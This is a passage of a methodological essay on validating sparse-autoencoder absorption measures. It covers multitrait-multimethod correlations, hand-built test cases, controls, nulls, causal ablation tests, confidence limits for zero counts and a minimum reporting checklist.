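| SAE (invented) | Letters, directional | Animals, directional | Letters, ablation | Animals, ablation |
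|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 25 | 50 | 4 | 8 |

The rank correlations between the columns are as follows.

| What the two columns share | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Measure only | 0.9 (directional), 0.9 (ablation) |
| Concept only | 0.3 (letters), −0.2 (animals) |
| Neither | 0.1, 0.1 |

The directional scores for letters and animals have a correlation of 0.9, but this is weak evidence that the letter test carries over to animals. Two measures of the same concept agree no better, on average, than two scores that differ in both measure and concept. For animals, SAE D has the worst directional score and the best ablation score. Each measure seems to reflect some property of the SAE that the other doesn't. The directional measure may reflect the number of latents that pass the cosine cut-off, and the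 ablation measure may reflect how often a single latent has a large effect.

Campbell and Fiske give a real example of the same problem. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. The correlations were only 0.08 and 0.19 when one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist.

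The invented scores show that something is wrong, but they don't identify the source. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of the construct. The third requirement may also be too strict for absorption. L0 affects absorption of both kinds, so letter and animal scores by the same measure should correlate somewhat even if both are valid. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 would remove much of this effect. Campbell and Fiske found that most published tests failed the third requirement, and thought that evidence of relative validity, beyond what the methods share, was perhaps all one could hope for.

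The choice of columns matters too. Campbell and Fiske describe a scale that runs from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Mean absorption and full absorption use the same probe, main latents and projections, so a high correlation between them is closer to reliability. The set-based measure in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* is somewhere in between, because it starts from the same main latents as the probe-based rate but doesn't use the projections. A decoder-based column raises a different problem, because the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured in *HiPACE* concerns parent-only coding. A low correlation with absorption scores would therefore not count against it.

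A measure can also fail by correlating too strongly with another measure. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence whose subtests correlated more strongly with a test of mental alertness than with one another. An absorption score that ranked SAEs exactly as L0 does would add nothing to L0, so L0 and the plain miss rate should have their own columns.

### How strong method effects can be

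In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this design to 56 benchmarks for language models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and correlated their rankings of 53 models. In a regression on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they divided formats only by whether a language model is the judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell slightly below zero.

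The design also revealed problems with individual benchmarks, such as BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Developers often report accuracy on BBQ as a measure of bias, but models' accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical item describes a man and a woman and asks which is strong, when the text doesn't give the answer. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

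The format of an absorption test may also affect its results. If first letters tested in the benchmark's fixed prompt score differently from families tested in ordinary text, the difference could come from the context rather than the kind of concept. Testing first letters in ordinary text, or animals in a fixed prompt, would help separate the two effects.

Desai and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole families of models, because models from one developer tend to score alike. SAEs also need to be resampled in groups. Six SAEs from one collection that differ only in L0 are not six independent pieces of evidence, and a study of 36 SAEs from one model provides less information about SAEs in general than a study of 36 independent SAEs would.

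### Known answers first

A researcher can use the correlations to decide whether to trust a measure, but needs more specific checks to find what is wrong with it. The checks are listed here roughly from least to most work, so that a faulty measure can be caught early.

| Check | Error that it catches |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data with a known answer | The score is high without absorption, or low with it |
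| Positive control at the same layer | The set-up could not have detected absorption |
| Random directions and shuffled families | Any direction or grouping gives a similar score |
| Matching on frequency, family size and accuracy | Concepts differ in something other than their kind |
| Held-out concepts | The method fits only the concepts used to develop it |
| Statistic fixed in advance | The researcher picked the best of many results |
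| Causal test | The model does not use what the measure detects |

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, offer a good model for the first check. They study how a language model represents a word such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. Their measure averages the activations for word i in class c and splits the average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

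Here μ is the overall average, α is the word's contribution, β is the class's contribution, and γ is whatever is specific to that word in that class. Because γ is the remainder, it also includes noise from the contexts in which the word happened to occur. To remove this noise, they estimate each part twice, from separate halves of the data, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

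Before drawing conclusions about language models, Houghton and colleagues ran the measure 252,000 times on vectors they had built from known parts. When they set a part to zero, the measure gave a false positive in about 5% of runs, as expected from a 95% interval. This rate varied with the width of the vectors, up to about 10%, and reached 14% for the class effect at a width of 8. When γ made up 10% of the structure, in vectors at least 768 wide with 24 observations per word and class, the median estimate was 10.07%. To test how often the method misses a real effect, they planted an overlap between the word and class directions. The measure detected it in 89% of runs at a width of 2,048, but in only 9% at a width of 8.

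They kept this check separate from an experiment in which they trained small networks on an artificial language. In that experiment, networks with ReLU units showed a γ effect in 45% of runs at the widest layer even when the language contained none. Without the first check, they could not have known whether the measure or the networks had produced the effect. An absorption measure needs the same two stages. A researcher should first write the encoder and decoder vectors by hand, and only then train an SAE on artificial data, because a trained SAE may absorb, hedge or fail in unplanned ways.

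Even a very small hand-built example can expose a problem. Take a family with n members whose activations follow the parent-plus-residual pattern v + αrᵢ, and give it a clean dictionary with one latent for v and one for each rᵢ. The parent latent fires at full strength on every member, so there is no absorption. A probe that separates the members from a neutral background will, in the simplest case, point along their average:

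p ∝ v + (α/n)(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Let α be the length of the residual relative to the shared part, and n the number of members in the family. On any member, the parent latent contributes 1 along the probe and the member's own latent contributes α²/n, up to a common scale. With α = 2 and four members, both contribute 1. The member's latent accounts for half of the projection and has a cosine of 0.35 with the probe, so it passes both thresholds for mean absorption, and the score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With the same α and 16 members, it accounts for only 20% of the projection, which is below the 40% threshold, so the score is 0.

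The same clean dictionary therefore scores 0.5 for a small family and 0 for a large one. Full absorption is 0 for both because the parent latent fires. A first-letter test would not reveal the problem, because a letter has thousands of members and the term α²/n is close to 0 even for long residuals.

A useful set of hand-built cases would include the clean dictionary, an absorbing one, a hedged one, and a family whose members share no direction. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) show how to grade a measure on such a set in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They study metrics for testing whether a simple explanation fits a complicated system. They paired systems with accepted explanations, from a simulated gas with its gas law to a transistor-level model of an old microprocessor, and added deliberately broken versions of each. On a normalised scale,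 a metric had to give at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. They contrast this with *SAEBench*, which scores desirable properties of an SAE without a known correct answer.

### Controls in the real model

A measure that passes on artificial data can still fail on a model if the code that applies it contains an error. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in existing code for switching off attention heads, the parallel units that pass information between tokens. The code set a slice of the attention layer's output to zero, but the layer has already mixed the outputs of all its heads by then, so the slice does not belong to any one of them. The correct version sets a head's own output to zero before the mixing.

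Huang ran both versions on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, with a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text. The heads' effects under the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than the correlation that the faulty version measured something unrelated, since two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would share none of their top five about 84% of the time. The faulty version still produced a complete ranking, with nothing to suggest a mistake.

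Huang's corrected code includes tests to check that the intervention zeroes only the requested slice and that removing the intervention restores the original output. For an SAE, the equivalent test is to check that switching off latent i changes the activation by exactly −fᵢdᵢ.

A positive control is a concept on which the measure ought to find absorption. Dvořák used first letters as a control, at the same layer and L0 as capitals, which made his zeros on capitals much more informative. A control with the same answer format would be better still. For a yes-or-no question about capitals, the matching control would be a yes-or-no question about letters, such as whether a word starts with S.

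An experimenter can also create a known case of absorption in the real SAE. For the word "dog", they would stop the "animal" latent from firing and add its usual contribution to the decoder vector of a dog-specific latent. The reconstruction of "dog" would barely change, and the measure should now count the word as absorbed. If it doesn't, a low score for animals is little evidence that absorption is rare among them.

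### What chance would give

A null is the score that a measure gives when the structure it looks for is absent. Dvořák used random directions, which give the simplest null for the directional measure. Real concepts can score above this null too easily, because a probe is a direction fitted to particular words, and the fitting alone may align it with latents for those words.

Shuffled families give a fairer comparison. The experimenter makes up groups such as "dog", "Monday" and "copper", trains a probe for each group, and computes the absorption score as usual. A probe can memorise such a list, so the score shows how much apparent absorption comes from memorising members. If real families score no higher, the measure has not detected anything about categories.

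The way to shuffle labels depends on whether a word's label varies between occurrences. Houghton and colleagues shuffled the labels "noun" and "verb" among the occurrences of each word, which kept the number of nouns and verbs the same for each word. That works because a word like "walk" occurs as both. Every occurrence of "dog" as an animal has the same label, so the experimenter has to move whole words between families. Shuffling single occurrences would put "dog" both inside and outside the same family. No probe could learn such labels, so the null would be too easy to beat.

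Nulls can match the components being tested more or less closely. Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. The average effect was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets, so some of the difference between heads was due to their layers. The selected heads had an effect of 0.412, well above both averages. For latents, a comparison set should match the candidates in how often and how strongly they fire.

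### Matching before comparing

Animal concepts and first-letter concepts differ in more than whether they involve meaning or spelling, for example in how common their words are. A researcher could isolate the effect of meaning by comparing "dog" and "horse" with equally common words that start with the same letters but don't name animals.

Family size also needs a control, as the clean dictionary above shows. One option is to treat 12 words that start with S as the whole family and train the probe on only those words. If the scores are then similar to those for the 12 months, family size is a likely explanation for the difference between months and ordinary letters.

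For ablation, the model's accuracy matters most. GPT-2 got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so switching off a head could not have lowered its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any answer. The log-probability of the correct answer changed in both cases. An absorption study should therefore compare concepts on which the model is similarly accurate, and measure a continuous quantity such as log-probability.

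### New concepts, and a plan made beforehand

A held-out test can use new examples, new words or new concepts, and each supports a different claim. Huang chose heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. The ranking of heads hardly changed (correlation 0.974), so it didn't depend on the particular examples. Testing on new examples doesn't establish that the heads are specific to copying, though. The difference between their effects on copying and on arithmetic was not clearly larger than the difference for random heads (p = 0.078).

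For categories, researchers should test the probe on words left out of its training, not only on new occurrences of training words. To claim that a measure works for categories in general, they also have to set its thresholds on some families and apply it unchanged to others. Zhang and colleagues did this for their decoder-based gap after their preregistered measure failed.

Fixing the statistic in advance matters because an absorption study involves so many choices. Three definitions of the score at four layers make 12 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one falling below p = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Huang's study is a good example of how to address this problem. After getting a p-value of 0.078 with 200 examples, Huang committed to a single larger run with 500, and the p-value rose to 0.274. The rerun would have been just as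 necessary if the first p-value had been 0.04.

### The causal test

Only the causal test shows whether the model uses the direction along which an absorbing latent writes. The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues included metrics that compare outputs, metrics that compare the information in internal states (roughly what a probe does), and metrics that intervene on the system. Only causal metrics reliably separated valid from invalid explanations. In six further experiments with carefully chosen faults, only the team's new metrics, which also disturb the parts of the system that an explanation leaves out, detected the faults in all six.

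The team designed the six faults to be invisible to passive observation or to appear only under particular interventions, so purely observational metrics were unlikely to detect them. This made the comparison somewhat uneven, but absorption studies face the same kind of fault. Two SAEs can give the same projection along a probe when the model uses that direction in one layer but not in another.

It also helps to disturb what an explanation leaves out. If a study names one absorbing latent for "dog", it implies that the other latents active on the word don't supply the category. Switching off the named latent tests only half of that claim. To test the other half, researchers must switch off the remaining candidates together and check that the model still treats a dog as an animal. If it doesn't, the named latent supplies at most part of the category information.

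### How much does a count of zero show?

Some of the most striking results about absorption are zeros, and a zero needs an upper limit. If the true rate is p and the tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tokens with no cases | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
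| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 273 | 1.1% |
| 727 | 0.4% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. A result of none in 9, the size of Dvořák's smallest sample, is compatible with a true rate above one in four. To show that the rate is below 5%, an experimenter needs about 60 independent tokens with no cases. Méloux and colleagues found a similar rule for detecting wrong explanations. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of trials needed to detect the error grows in proportion to 1/p, regardless of the model's size.

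The formula assumes independent tokens, but tokens from one family are seldom independent because absorption often depends on the word. If a latent absorbs "starts with S" on one occurrence of "short", it will probably do so on the next. Suppose a sample contains 30 occurrences of each of nine animals, 270 in total. If an SAE absorbs each animal either every time or never, the sample has only nine independent observations, and a count of zero gives an upper limit of 28% on the absorption rate instead of 1.1%.

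Most cases will be less extreme. Statisticians describe the similarity within a group by a correlation ρ, and with m tokens per group they divide the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 270 tokens are then equivalent to about 40 independent tokens, and the upper limit is roughly 7%.

Even different words may not be independent, because one latent can absorb a concept on many words, as the "st" latent did for S-words.

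When there are some positive cases, a researcher can resample whole words or whole families, as Desai and colleagues did with families of models. When every case is zero, every resample also contains only zeros, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and wrongly looks perfectly precise. The formula above, with the number of independent words in place of n, is a better guide in that case.

### Ablation is no gold standard

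Critics could object that this approach relies too heavily on ablation. Setting a component to zero can put the model into a state that never occurred in its training, and Huang warns that part of an effect may come from that. A single ablation also misses cases in which several latents contribute to the same effect. If ablation and the directional score disagree, the ablation result may therefore be the one that is wrong.

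The criterion used to validate a measure may be no more valid than the measure itself. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a psychologist who tests for rigidity by counting dots in a drawing and uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The rating turns out to rest partly on a patient's having straightened a desk blotter. In such cases, they write, "the criterion is no more valid than the test", and a correlation shows only that the two have something in common. The multitrait-multimethod design likewise compares measures with one another without treating any of them as the truth.

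An imperfect criterion can also lead to a better one. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists found a theory that explained why, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A directional score might come to be trusted in the same way if it agreed with ablation in the early layers, where both work, and then made correct predictions where ablation doesn't work. So far it has done this only for first letters, and the evidence there is incomplete.

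Researchers can make ablation more reliable by running it three ways, replacing a latent's activity with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input. If all three give the same result, it is unlikely to be caused by ablation putting the model in an unnatural state.

### The model may not share our categories

A second objection is that WordNet's "chordate", or even "animal", may not correspond to anything in the model. A researcher could then report absorption of a concept the model never had. Desai and colleagues encountered a similar problem with benchmarks. When two tests of "bias" give different results, one may be faulty, or they may define bias differently, and nobody can tell which without a precise definition of the intended concept.

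This is a good reason to test the concept before testing for absorption. If the probe misses most unseen members of the category or accepts its close neighbours, researchers should report that and stop.

A measure shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with the criterion used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes to the church. Churchgoers should score differently from other people on average, but some churchgoers dislike the church and some people who don't attend like it. They add that too close a match can be suspicious. An intelligence test that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would probably be measuring age. Similarly, a probe that separates animals from everything else without error may be detecting something simpler, such as the format of the examples.

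A researcher may also revise the category after looking at the errors, for example by dropping sponges from "animal". This is reasonable as long as the revised list is then tested on new words. Otherwise, the researcher could explain away any missed word by declaring that it was never a member.

### The price of validation

Full validation from scratch takes a lot of compute. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 GPUs to collect their data. But they released the results, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and reuse the rest of the data. If SAE researchers published scores for each token as well as averages, others could add new columns to the table in the same way.

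Many of the checks take little computation. Hand-built dictionaries need no language model. Huang's whole pipeline for GPT-2 small, including both sets of controls, ran in about 200 seconds on a personal computer's processor. The 1,000 control sets required no further model runs because Huang drew them from effects already measured for all 144 heads. In most systems that Méloux and colleagues tested, 30 interventions were enough to recognise a bad explanation, although rare faults took more.

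The amount of validation should also depend on the claim. A team needs a positive control and a null if it uses the letter score to compare two versions of its own SAE, but it needs most of the checks on the list if it claims that an SAE has less absorption for concepts in general.

### A minimum report

An absorption score is hard to interpret, and nearly impossible to compare with another, without the following information.

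| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Concept | The definition, the source of the labels, how the study handled words with several senses, and the number of families, words and tokens |
| SAE | The model, layer, design, width and L0, with the reconstruction error and the share of dead latents |
| Probe | The negative examples, the F1 score on held-out words, and the range of a · p on tokens that the probe classifies correctly |
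| Main latents | The selection rule, how many it chose, and their precision and recall |
| Measure | The version of the score and every threshold, including the minimum cosine, the required share or lead, and the maximum number of absorbing latents |
| Result | The number of cases and the number of tokens tested, with an interval that treats words or families as the units, or an upper limit if the count is zero |
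| Controls | First letters at the same layer, random directions, and shuffled families of the same size |
| Causal test | The intervention, the answer format, the model's accuracy and the size of the effect, or a statement that the study has no such test |
| Plan | Which choices the researchers made before seeing the results, and which concepts they held out |

The row on main latents is easy to neglect. *Tree SAE* counts a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4, and a study of categories needs a similar minimum. If no latent reaches it, a low absorption score may only mean that the SAE has no latent for the concept.
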